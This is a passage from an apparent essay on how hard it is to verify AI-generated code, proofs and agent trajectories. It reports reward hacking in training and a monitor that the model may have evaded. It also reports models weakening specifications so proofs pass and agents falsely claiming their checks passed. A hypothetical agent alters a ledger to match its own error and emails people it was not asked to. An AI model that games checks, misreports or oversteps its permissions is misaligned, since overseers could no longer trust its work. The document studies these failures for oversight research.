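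Making the tests more demanding helped, but adding more tests often didn't. Requiring solutions to pass two tests instead of one raised the trained model's scores by about three percentage points. Requiring three or four gave worse results than requiring two, because the extra tests removed a disproportionate number of hard problems from the training data.

This can happen because each additional test is another chance to reject a correct program. If each test has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, one test rejects 10% of correct solutions and four reject about 34%. Tests for hard problems are probably wrong more often, because the model that writes them has to work out the right answers.

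To see how good the tests were, Gureja and colleagues had programmers examine 300 of the model's solutions and the simplest kind of tests for them. The programmers judged only 21% of the tests to be correct and complete, and 54% to be correct but incomplete. Of the solutions that failed the model's tests, 49% passed tests written by the junior programmers. Those tests may have missed some real errors, but the result suggests the filter was discarding many valid solutions.

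Accepting solutions that passed only 60–80% of the tests generally produced better models than requiring 100%. On one difficult benchmark, the looser standard helped when the tests were thorough but hurt when they were simple. Letting a strong model choose among the solutions without running them worked about as well as using the more thorough tests.

Even poor tests carried some information about which programs were correct. In another comparison, the researchers trained some models on solutions that passed the tests and others on solutions to the same problems that failed. The models trained on passing solutions scored three points higher. These are modest differences in a small model, and the experiments didn't use reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to exploit errors in the tests.

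### Whether the asymmetry has reversed

*The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by the Qwen Team, argues that coding agents can now produce complex candidate solutions more easily than anyone can reliably verify them, and that verification stays difficult as models improve.

The first premise is that human intent is underspecified. A test or a list of criteria only approximates what somebody wants, and people often can't fully say what they want until a counterexample shows them what they left out. The company with the meeting rooms, for instance, may not think about cleaning time until two meetings are booked back to back.

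The Qwen Team encountered this problem in its own training data, which it built from real pull requests. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions, and some tests required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. To find such tasks, the team used an existing model as a judge instead of training a new one. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the judge's best scores were about 95 out of 100 for recognising unclear instructions and about 81 for recognising tests that didn't match their instructions. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, which fits OpenAI's findings.

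The second premise is that training widens the gap between the approximation and the intent, because models learn to exploit whatever the check misses. On three coding benchmarks, more than a quarter of one model's attempts passed the tests while using a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the existing fix. During training, its test scores could stay high while its performance without shortcuts got worse. Researchers then added a monitor that examined the model's actions and penalised shortcuts. Attempts that passed using shortcuts fell below 1%, and the share of problems solved without them rose from about 40% to about 61%.

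A similar problem arose when the team trained models to build web pages. Judges that saw only the source code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, so the models learned to write longer code. The team avoided this with a system that clicked through each page in a browser and judged what happened. Running the pages was a better check than looking at them, even without a fixed list of expected outputs.

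The paper also cites Rice's theorem as support, but the theorem rules out only a method that works on every program.

The first premise is true, but it makes producing harder as well. If nobody knows whether back-to-back bookings should conflict, an agent can't reliably write the right function and a tester can't reliably check it. The claim that checking is harder therefore depends on comparing it with writing a plausible program rather than a correct one. If people recognise a counterexample when they see one, they can also confirm some flaws without being able to write a complete specification.

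The second premise is well supported, but it concerns checks that stay the same while the generator learns from them. The Qwen Team kept updating its monitor by having another agent inspect recent attempts for new shortcuts, and it reports that this worked. If so, the experiment is evidence that people can, at least for now, repair a check that a generator has learned to get around. It doesn't show that checking is harder than producing, and the paper itself draws the weaker conclusion that verifiers have to keep improving along with generators.

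The repair may have worked less well than reported, because the team used the same monitor to train the model and to count the remaining shortcuts. If the model had learned a shortcut the monitor couldn't detect, it would have counted as honest. The reported fall to below 1% may therefore include some evasion as well as real improvement, and the figures don't show how much of each.

The paper's strongest evidence that checking is difficult comes from larger tasks, in which agents write whole projects from a description. The team had a model evaluate up to four versions of each project and compared its choices with the original projects' test results. With its best instructions, the evaluator chose the best version 67% of the time. Its mistakes included judging code without running it, repairing bugs before scoring the project, and discounting failed tests. Even more detailed instructions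 lowered the figure to 60%. These results measure how well the evaluator ranks projects, not how hard the projects are to build, so they don't establish whether checking is easier than building. The original tests may also penalise valid designs or miss defects.

Users can also act as verifiers, and the Qwen Team considers them the most faithful ones. The team analysed more than 500,000 rounds of conversation between professional engineers and a coding assistant. About 20% of the engineers' replies after their initial requests were negative, 3.5% were positive, and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback improved the assistant on all five benchmarks tested. But users can complain only about problems they notice, so a neutral reply doesn't mean the code is sound.

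None of these experiments compares the effort or skill needed to check a program with that needed to write a correct one. Checking can become the bottleneck without becoming harder than producing. Suppose a programmer needs ten hours to write a change and two hours to check one. If an agent can write the change in five minutes, nearly all the remaining human work is checking, but checking still takes only a fifth of the time the programmer would have spent writing. The comparison changes if the programmer also has to spend hours repairing the tests each time the agent learns to get around them. The Qwen Team doesn't report how much work its repairs took.

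## Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs

A test covers only the inputs that somebody chose. The short argument that the repaired midpoint function is correct covers all $2^{61}$ pairs of positions, but a person has to check it and might miss a mistake. A proof checker is a program that checks such arguments mechanically.

### How a proof checker certifies a program

Someone has to supply a program, a specification in formal logic, and a proof that the program meets the specification on every allowed input. The proof therefore certifies the whole program rather than a single output. Each step must follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule, so the checker only has to compare steps with rules, whatever the program is for. In proof assistants such as Isabelle, Lean and Coq (now called Rocq), a small core called the kernel does this checking. If the kernel is sound, it won't accept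 an invalid proof, whoever wrote it.

Dafny and Verus automate more of the work. The programmer adds annotations to the code, the tool turns them into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them. The user usually writes less but has to trust more software. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, describes how random testing exposed fifty bugs in Frama-C, an analysis platform for C, and led commercial hardware verifiers to "prove" false claims. He isn't fully convinced that such bugs are dangerous in practice.

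### A valid proof of a useless function

Suppose someone wants a sorting function and writes this in Dafny:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. It requires that whenever position `i` comes before position `j` in the output, the number at `i` is no larger than the number at `j`. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no positions, so no pair can be out of order. The function therefore meets the specification, and Dafny is right to accept it. The author forgot to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input.

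Some obvious repairs still leave gaps. Take the input 2, 1, 1:

| The output must be ordered and also... | A wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| (nothing else) | the empty list |
| have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length and use only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| have the same length and use all the input's numbers and no others | 1, 2, 2 |
| contain each number exactly as often as the input does | none |

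The last version is correct and takes one more line: `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`. The author now has to write a real sorting algorithm and prove it correct. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. The proof depends on a loop invariant, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. The invariant here is that after $k$ rounds the first $k$ numbers are in order and the list still contains the same numbers as the input. This is true at the start, when $k$ is zero. If it is true after $k$ rounds, putting the next number in its place makes it true after $k+1$. When $k$ reaches the length of the list, the whole list is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, as the specification requires.

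A machine can check these three claims once someone has written down the invariant. Thinking of the invariant is harder, and a programmer can write insertion sort without ever stating it.

### What the proof of seL4 cost

The best-known case is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, counts 8,700 lines of C in the kernel and reports that the proof covers 7,500 of them. The proof is 200,000 lines of handwritten Isabelle, about 27 for each verified line of C.

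Slides by NICTA (2009), the Australian research organisation that ran the project, break down its roughly 25 person-years of work. Designing the kernel took two person-years, writing the first C version took two weeks, and debugging and testing took two months. The proof took 12 person-years, more than five times as much as those steps combined, and the team spent another 10 on general tools and theory. NICTA estimated that repeating the verification would take 6 person-years. It put the project's cost at $6 million, compared with $87 million for a high grade of conventional security certification, so the proof may have been a cheap way to certify the kernel even though it made the kernel much more expensive to produce.

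Testing found 16 bugs, while verification found 160 in the C code, about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification. Attempting a proof therefore also reveals flaws, including flaws in the specification, but mainly those that make the proof harder. It is unlikely to reveal a forgotten requirement, as in the sorting example, because the omission makes the proof easier.

The proof also needs maintenance. According to Donaldson, re-verifying the kernel after adding one feature took about a person-year. The original proof assumed that the C compiler was correct, but *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the compiled binary behaves as the C code specifies.

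### What testing found in a verified compiler

CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves like the source program. Of its 42,000 lines of Coq, about 6,000 are the compiler, 4,000 define the languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues reported three years of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), they reported that every compiler except CompCert had bugs in the middle end, the stage between reading the source and producing machine code. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which they could find no wrong-code errors, after about six years of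 processor time.

This is unusually good evidence that proved properties hold in practice, because the testers had an independent way to find failures and were already finding them in the other compilers. Earlier versions of CompCert evidently did produce some wrong code, since every compiler did, but not because of the middle-end bugs that the others had. The case is also favourable because people had already worked out in great detail what a C compiler should do.

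### Models that write the proofs

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, tested ten models on 1,006 programming contest problems in Rust, with Verus as the checker. GPT-5.5 had the best score on each of these four tasks:

| Given | The model writes | Solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Code | 97.51% |
| Description | Specification | 57.16% |
| Correct specification and code | Proof | 13.82% |
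| Description | All three | 6.76% |

In May 2026, the best model could write nearly all of the programs but could prove few of them correct, even when given a correct specification. The benchmark's own solutions show a similar imbalance, with a median of 33 lines of code and 94 lines of proof.

The proof score understates what models can do now. It came from single attempts, and with ten rounds of repair GPT-5.5 proved 48.5% of a 200-problem subset. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, July 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the core of Iris, a Coq framework for reasoning about concurrent programs, with the experts' proofs removed. The model proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them at the first attempt. Experts had already stated every lemma, which is a large part of the work. The model probably didn't succeed by remembering the published proofs, because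 its own differed from them except in trivial cases. It also proved 72 lemmas that had no earlier proof in Lean, although similar proofs existed in Coq.

Then in October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for every problem in a slightly different version of VeriContest. The researchers translated the specifications and code into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The researchers work for the company that makes the verifier, but Lean's kernel checked every proof. They also tested Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task, using the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and allowing ten tries each. It proved 49, but only 18 on the first try.

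The agents in the main run had up to 40 official checks per theorem. Unlike retrying against imperfect tests, repeated checking can't let a false proof through if the kernel is sound, so it only takes more time and money.

These results concern only the third row of the table. The agents received both the specification and the code, and Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how much of this applies to customers' software, where someone has to write the specification from scratch. The programs are also short. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that in March models failed to prove a theorem from seL4 that experts prove in three steps using lemmas prepared for the purpose. Nobody seems to have repeated that test with the newest models.

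Scores for "verified code" are easy to misread because benchmarks involve different tasks. *P³* (2026) sorts them by what the model has to write. The model writes only proofs in DafnyBench, code and proofs in Vericoding, and code, proofs and specifications in Verina. *AxDafny* (2026) notes that most public Dafny benchmarks test proof writing rather than programming.

### The same algorithms in three systems

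The choice of checker matters as well. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, wrote matching specifications for 77 classical algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and asked models for code and proofs. Gemini 3 Flash had 15 rounds to repair its answers:

| | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the checker | 55.8% | 26.0% | 9.1% |
| Also judged to be the requested algorithm | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |

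Dafny's solver fills in many proof steps by itself. In Verus, models often struggled to write code that the tool could parse, and in Lean they had to find each proof step and sometimes cited lemmas that didn't exist. Newer models do well in Lean, so these gaps may be due more to the limits of early 2026 models than to the systems.

The difference between the two rows is still a useful warning. Another model judged whether each accepted program met the task's requirements, and more than a quarter of the Dafny programs failed. Some contained cheats, such as an instruction to assume a contradiction, from which anything follows. A mechanical rule can catch such cheats. VeriContest runs Verus in a mode that forbids them, and Serbanuta and colleagues rejected any proof that relied on extra assumptions.

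Other programs had valid proofs but used a simpler algorithm than the one requested, such as the union-find data structure without the step that makes it fast. Their outputs were correct, and because the specification described only outputs, no proof could reveal that the programs were too slow.

### When "verified" means very little

It is riskier for the same model to write the program, the specification and the proof, because it can make the proof easier by weakening the specification. *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026) found signs of this when Claude Sonnet 4 tried to verify ten small Python functions. When the model couldn't prove a complicated requirement, it fell back on the simplest specification. The sample is tiny and the model is old.

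In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier research system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on simple Python exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, so Dafny had proved things like termination and nothing about whether the answer was right. The prompt, copied from the original system, contained an example with no `ensures` line, which probably explains much of this.

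Their own system does require each component to refer to a separate specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs still failed hidden tests, though Vempaty and colleagues say faulty translation or tests could account for some of these failures. Among contest programs that were verified and passed the tests, only 41% had specifications that passed VeriContest's checks. Most of those programs appear to have been correct, but their proofs didn't establish that.

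A model trained to get proofs accepted would have a stronger form of the same incentive. It is hard to get a small kernel to accept an invalid proof, so if the model learned to cheat, it would do so through the specification.

### Who reads the specification

Certifying a program that has a proof involves two jobs. The first is checking the proof, which is mechanical and takes no skill. The second is reading the specification to judge whether it matches what the client intended, which no proof checker can do.

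Supporters of formal proof reply that this is a much smaller task than reviewing code, because a specification describes what a program should do without describing how, and models can now write the proof. The argument is convincing for sorting, where two lines describe every correct function and stay the same when somebody replaces insertion sort with something faster. Donaldson and his collaborators chose to verify the software that runs language models partly because the calculation has a clean mathematical definition, however elaborate the optimised code becomes.

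Many specifications aren't so short. VeriContest's specifications have a median length of 26 lines, compared with 33 for the code. CompCert's definitions of its languages are two thirds as long as the compiler. Writing a formal specification for the meeting-room function would at least force someone to decide whether back-to-back bookings conflict, but a reader who doesn't know formal logic may not notice which answer the author chose.

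Experts also miss gaps in specifications. After human reviewers had examined VeriContest's specifications for completeness, Xie and colleagues generated wrong outputs and checked which ones the specifications allowed. They found 60 incomplete specifications. One, for a function that returns the first and last positions of a number in a list, allowed the answer −9, −8. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of specification errors in 10% of Verina, another benchmark whose makers had used tests to check its specifications.

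Not every specification can be tested this way. When Serbanuta and colleagues restated VeriContest's specifications for their own tool, tests validated 658 of the 1,007. They relied on an AI agent to review the rest, and for 178 of those the review covered only a sample of 40. The reviews found no errors, but the final theorems depend on these reviews as much as on Lean's kernel.

A critic can help with specifications as it does with code. Someone who can't read Dafny can still understand the problem when a critic points out that their specification for sorting would accept an empty list as output. But they, or someone they trust, have to understand the whole specification to certify it.

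## Judging an agent's record of actions

Tests and proofs check a program, which anyone can run again. An agent that updates records or sends messages may leave no program behind, so a reviewer has to judge the final state and the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of its actions and observations. That record can run to hundreds of steps, the final state may sit in systems the reviewer can't open, and some of the actions are irreversible. The agent may also have reached a good result in a way its user would never have allowed.

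### One run and three checks

Suppose a company asks an agent to compare its 40 supplier invoices for March with the amounts in its ledger, and to email Dana, the finance manager, the total owed to each supplier. The agent takes 120 steps. At step 31 it reads an invoice for €1,840 as €1,480. At step 90 it notices that its figure is €360 lower than the one in the ledger, and at step 94 it changes the ledger to match. At step 118 it emails the totals to Dana and, by mistake, to a mailing list that includes people outside the company.

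| Check | Question | What the reviewer must look at |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Are the totals right, did only Dana get them, and did anything else change? | The 40 invoices, the ledger before and after, the sent email |
| Process | Did the agent work in an acceptable way? | Which invoices it opened, every change it made, what it had permission to change, and whether its final report matches its actions |
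| Failure location | Which step made the run fail? | The steps in order, and what would have happened if one had gone differently |

To check the outcome, a reviewer has to open the misread invoice or find an older copy of the ledger. The totals in the email look plausible, and they match the current ledger because the agent made them match. If a critic points to step 94, though, a person can confirm the problem in a minute by looking at that step and one invoice.

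A run can also pass the outcome check and fail the process check. Suppose the agent had opened only 35 invoices and copied the other five amounts from February. If those suppliers charge the same every month, the totals are right, but the company shouldn't trust the agent with April's invoices.

A reviewer can keep a defect out of a product by rejecting the code change, but can't undo the stray email by rejecting the agent's run. In Trębacz and colleagues' formula for when a finding is worth showing to a person, checking after the email goes out therefore lowers $S$, the loss that a correct finding prevents. Suppose that verifying a finding and raising a false alarm each count as a loss of 1, and that catching the wrong address prevents a loss of 10 before the email goes out but only 2 afterwards. The finding is then worth showing beforehand if it has more than an 18% chance of being correct,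 but afterwards only if the chance is above 67%.

### Telling success from near-success

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice the detail that makes a long run fail. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. Each recording is a success under its own instruction, but swapping in the other instruction from the pair turns it into a failure that looks like finished work. In one 115-step recording, the annotator draws a pentagon in a logo where the swapped instruction asks for a triangle, then recolours and exports the logo exactly as requested.

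The benchmark has 523 successes and 850 failures, with a median of 121 steps. Lù and colleagues report balanced accuracy, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The best judge, GPT-5.5 working through OpenAI's Codex tool, scored 80.9% on the 528 hardest cases and 92.6% on 683 easier ones. On the hard cases it rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes. Claude Opus 4.7 judged roughly 75% of each correctly.

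The final screenshot of a run contained almost none of the evidence needed to judge it. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open-weight model, had a balanced accuracy of 49.1% when it saw only the instruction and that screenshot. With the list of actions but no screenshots, it reached 57.7%.

Judges were worst at identifying harmful side effects, such as an unrequested post to a channel that all staff could read. GPT-5.5 both rejected the run and correctly labelled the failure in only 24% of these cases, and no other judge did better than 12%. GPT-5.5's low figure partly reflects wrong labels on runs it rejected. It accepted about 30 of the 301 hard failures, so it must have rejected at least 77 of the 107 that were side effects. The label still matters to a person who has to decide whether there is something to clean up.

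These are near misses that people made on purpose. Agents also get stuck in loops, crash or drift from the task, and those failures may be easier to spot.

### How much work the people did

In this benchmark, checking a run took people longer than performing it. The 850 recordings last 166 hours, or about 12 minutes each. The company that supplied the annotators reports about three hours of review per recording, spread over several rounds. Even the shortest round, which covered the mismatched pairs, took 15 minutes per case. But the 12 minutes exclude the time spent designing the tasks. With that included, the annotators spent four hours per recording. The reviewers were also building a benchmark and were probably more thorough than a busy manager would be.

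As with code, failures were easier to confirm than successes. All 850 mismatched pairs were kept as failures, but doubts about 327 of the 850 recordings meant to be successes could not be resolved, even though a professional had made each one to carry out its instruction.

Some of a judge's apparent errors may be disagreements about what counts as success, because people also disagree with each other. Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent reviewers agree, but two other papers did. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs by phone-using agents, and pairs of them agreed on success or failure 88.4% of the time. In *TraceDance* (2026), a panel of model judges agreed with people on 81.0% of pass-or-fail decisions, about as often as two people agreed with each other, although the models tended to give higher scores.

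### Training a verifier on coding records

For coding agents, tests can supply the right answers on a much larger scale. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model to read an agent's record and decide whether the agent had fixed a software issue. The model first learned to imitate explanations that GPT-5.5 had written after comparing a successful and a failed attempt at the same issue. It then learned by trial and error, with a reward whenever its verdict matched the test results.

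On 43,445 new records of agent runs, the model's accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. About 66% of the runs had succeeded, so accepting every run would have matched the model's accuracy after the first stage. The final version accepted 85% of the successful runs and 36% of the failed ones. 82% of the runs it accepted had succeeded, a verifier gain of 16 points. On one of the three sources of tasks, its accuracy was 62%, which is worse than accepting every run.

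Hu and Chong's test used records from only one agent and excluded those longer than 64,000 tokens, which are the hardest to read. Larger models may do better. The verifier reads the whole process, but it is trained only to predict whether the tests pass, so a run that passed by reward hacking counts as a success.

### Judging how the agent worked

In *AgentLens*, Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) score outcome and process separately. They work for a company that sells a coding assistant, and they test agents on 16 programming scenarios with simulated users, one neutral and one rude. Mechanical checks determine, for example, whether the tests pass and whether the agent changed files it should have left alone. Model judges then rate the end result, how well the agent followed instructions, its use of tools, its avoidable mistakes and how pleasant it was to work with.

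Mechanical checks and scores for following instructions can rank agents in opposite orders. DeepSeek V4 Flash passed the mechanical checks in 87.5% of runs but scored 50 out of 100 for following instructions, because it often skipped required steps. GPT-5.5 passed in 75.0% of runs and scored 70. The reviews also showed that some agents claimed all checks had passed when their own records contained failures. Once someone has found the relevant line in the log, a person can confirm that such a claim is false by reading that line.

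Podivilov and colleagues found human annotation of these records "exhausting and error-prone". In small, informal experiments that they don't treat as conclusive, a model judge seemed to agree with their annotators at least as often as the annotators agreed with one another. The verdict also depends on which model is judging. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each compared GPT-5.5's runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6's, they picked different winners in 23% of comparisons. In most of those disagreements, each judge preferred the agent from its own family, especially on pleasantness.

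People don't fully agree about single actions either. Five annotators for *ScopeBench* (2026) marked the tool calls that went beyond what an agent was allowed to do, and their agreement was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each record looking for invented information. They agreed with a model judge reasonably well on errors of fact and procedure, but only slightly on errors of logic and reference. In the invoice run, most people would probably object to the change in the ledger, but they might disagree about copying five amounts from February.

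### Splitting one judgement into several

A judge asked whether a run was correct may focus on whatever is most noticeable. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore asked Gemini 2.5 Flash three narrower questions about runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks: whether the agent met every requirement, whether the output had the expected form, and whether the record was free of signs of failure. Given a successful and a failed run at the same task, the model scored the successful one higher 75.2–76.4% of the time with any one question and 78.3% with all three.

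The improvement is small, and some of it may come from averaging several judgements. In a related test, asking the same question 16 times instead of once raised accuracy from 74.7% to 77.5%.

The scoring method also affects whether a judge can separate good runs from bad ones. In one task, the agent had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. In the successful run, the agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs. In the failed run, it never compared them on the real database and built a new database instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as the judge, noted this difference but gave it too little weight, describing it as minor. When it gave whole-number scores from 1 to 5, the two runs tied in 88 of 100 attempts. Kwok and colleagues then used a 20-point scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model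 gave each one. This ranked the successful run higher in 77 of 100 attempts.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Locating a failure should be easier than judging success in one respect, since the judge already knows that the run failed. But it has to work out what would have happened if a step had gone differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define this precisely. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected. The mistake is decisive if

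$$Z(\tau)\,\bigl(1 - Z(\tau^{(t)})\bigr) = 1,$$

and the judge has to name the earliest decisive mistake.

Which mistake counts as decisive depends on how much of the later run may change when we correct it. If nothing else changes, neither the misread invoice at step 31 nor the stray email is decisive, because the run still fails when only one of them is corrected. Zhang and colleagues let the later steps adjust "to ensure correctness", which makes step 31 decisive. Taken literally, though, that rule would also make a harmless slip at step 5 decisive, because correcting it would make every later step correct too.

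Researchers collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Three experts spent about 84 hours finding the decisive step in each failure, or roughly 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15–30% of their answers before discussing them. The best automated methods named the responsible agent in 53.5% of failures and the decisive step in 14.2%. For the one system that people had designed by hand, the best method named the step in under 9% of failures.

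*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) asked models to find every error in a record rather than the decisive one. Its 148 records contain 841 errors, an average of nearly six each. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, scoring 11% on a strict measure that gives credit only when a model identifies both an error's location and its type, out of more than 20 types.

These judges date from early 2025 or before, and current models may do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) still uses the same two measures, agent accuracy and step accuracy. But better models won't remove the uncertainty in the labels. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a language model to decide whether its labels of causes make sense, so the answers it counts as correct are also a model's judgement.

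### Doing the task and judging it

*BEFORE THE ROLLOUT ENDS* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing how well a model does an agent's task with how well the same model judges attempts at it. Two open-weight models each made up to eight attempts at the issues in SWE-bench Verified, wrote criteria for comparing their own attempts, and picked the one they judged best. Kwok and colleagues ran a similar test with a different model as judge.

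| Who made the attempts | Judge | Random attempt correct | Judge's choice correct | Perfect judge | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | itself | 58.6% | 63.4% | 76.2% | 27% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | itself | 64.5% | 69.4% | 78.6% | 35% |
| Three models (SWE-bench Verified) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 (Terminal-Bench) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% | 38% |

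Every judge did better than chance at choosing among attempts at the same task, so each could partly tell which runs had worked. But the judges got only a quarter to two fifths of the possible gain, as the last column shows. If judging were much easier than doing, that share would be close to 100%.

The bottom row is the most encouraging for oversight because Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older and presumably much weaker model than GPT-5.5, improved GPT-5.5's results by choosing among its attempts. Kwok and colleagues' comparison of models on these benchmarks doesn't include Gemini 2.5 Flash's own score, so we can't say how far the work it judged exceeded its own ability. It also only had to rank the runs, not identify which ones had failed, and more than one in eight of the runs it chose were failures.

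The other experiments don't allow this comparison. People performed the tasks in AgentHorizon, and Hu and Chong's verifier never tried to fix the issues. AgentLens usually used GPT-5.4 as the judge but didn't include it among the agents it ranked. Zhang and colleagues included only runs that had failed.

### Giving the judge tools

A judge with tools can search a long record instead of reading all of it at once. On AgentHorizon's hard cases, tool access raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 68.6% to 80.9%, left Gemini 3.1 Pro's almost unchanged, and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's from 77.6% to 70.4%. These differences may not be due to tools alone, because the judges without tools received shrunken screenshots. The software around the model also affected scores, with Qwen scoring 71.6% in one agent program and 51.2% in another.

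These tools only search the record. Letting the judge open the ledger or the mailbox could help more. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives its judge a list of differences between the database the agent should have left and the one it left, or more generally a list of changes to the database, so that the judge can trace each discrepancy to its cause. Comparing the company's ledger before and after the run would likewise reveal the edit at step 94, however long the record was. AgentLens has a mechanical check of this kind, which fails a run if the agent changed any file outside an approved set.

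Such comparisons make side effects easy to detect if someone saved the earlier state and listed the acceptable changes. They don't show whether the totals are right, which the judge still needs the invoices to check, or what happened in other people's systems after the email arrived. The Qwen Team's evaluator could run whole software projects but still often failed to pick the best version, so access alone doesn't make a judge reliable. None of these experiments had one judge assess the same runs with and without access to the live systems, so we don't know how much such access restores the advantage of checking over doing the work.

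### Predicting failure before the end

Yao and colleagues also tried judging runs before they finished. They compared several unfinished runs on criteria such as whether the agent had reproduced the bug, and continued only the promising ones. With a limit of 20 steps on the unfinished runs, Nemotron solved 64.8% of the issues, slightly more than the 63.4% it solved with complete runs, and used about 15% as many tokens as judging complete runs. Qwen needed a limit of 40 steps to do better than it did with complete runs, and saved only about a quarter of the tokens. Early judging worked partly because the agents rarely abandoned a wrong first guess about the cause of a bug.

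Unlike the other judge, the early judge had lessons that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from past runs whose results were known. Its task is also easier than certifying, because it only has to rank attempts at the same issue. It doesn't matter if all its scores are too high by the same amount, and a mistake mostly wastes computing time. In a related training experiment, early scores agreed with the final tests on only 60.9% of pairs, where chance is 50%. The model trained on those scores still did about as well as one trained on the tests, solving 51.6% of new issues compared with 49.7%. Such weak scores can be useful over thousands of comparisons, but they give little information about any single run.

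Kwok and colleagues suggest using a judge's running score as an early warning. The score rose with step number in successful runs (correlation 0.85), but it rose almost as consistently in failed runs (0.77), so a rising score is weak evidence that a run is going well. In the invoice run, everything after step 31 would look like progress.

Predicting early that an agent will fail is also different from checking a particular action. The company's best chance to stop the stray email is at step 117, when the agent has written the message but not sent it. Dana or a colleague could then see in a few seconds that the address is wrong, without reading the other steps. They would still need the invoice to see that one total is €360 too low.

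## Cases in which checking requires redoing the work

Someone has to add up the 40 invoices again to be sure that the totals in the invoice agent's email are right. This is re-derivation, which means checking a result by redoing all or nearly all of the work that produced it. The checker needs about as much skill and time as the person or model that did the work.

You can tell how close a check comes to re-derivation from the ratio

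$$k = \frac{\text{cost of checking}}{\text{cost of producing}}.$$

For a completed sudoku, $k$ is small. For adding up invoices, it is about one.

The time to check work and the time to produce it should be measured for the same worker, because otherwise their ratio mostly reflects how fast the agent is. The ratio also depends on whether production time includes failed attempts. A researcher may run 20 simulations before one works, and a checker has to repeat only the last.

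### Why some checks cost as much as the work

Sometimes there is no independent way to know the right answer. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to simulate its emergency department with a second doctor, and the simulation gives an average wait of 27 minutes. The hospital hasn't hired the doctor yet, so it has no measured wait to compare with this figure, and 20 or 40 minutes would have looked just as reasonable. The obvious check is to write a second simulation and compare the results.

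Checking also takes a lot of work when the claim is that nothing was missed. Suppose an agent changes a function and reports that it has updated all 200 places that call it. A reviewer can look at the 200 edits quickly, but that doesn't rule out a 201st call, so the reviewer has to search the code again. If the compiler rejects calls to functions that don't exist, the reviewer can rename the function and see which calls fail to compile. But this doesn't work for programs that build function names while running, or for calls from code that the reviewer doesn't have. No tool can list every vulnerability in a program, so checking a claim that none were missed means repeating the search, with no clear point at which to stop. This may take more work than the original search, although finding a single missed vulnerability would refute the claim.

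In other cases, the justification for the answer is as long as the work itself. A long proof written in ordinary mathematical language is one example, because a mistake in any step can invalidate the conclusion. Following a proof is normally much easier than discovering it, but authors leave out steps they consider routine, and the more they leave out, the closer checking comes to proving the theorem again. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes the correctness of research-level proofs as "hard to establish without expert review".

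### Research judged by people who had already done it

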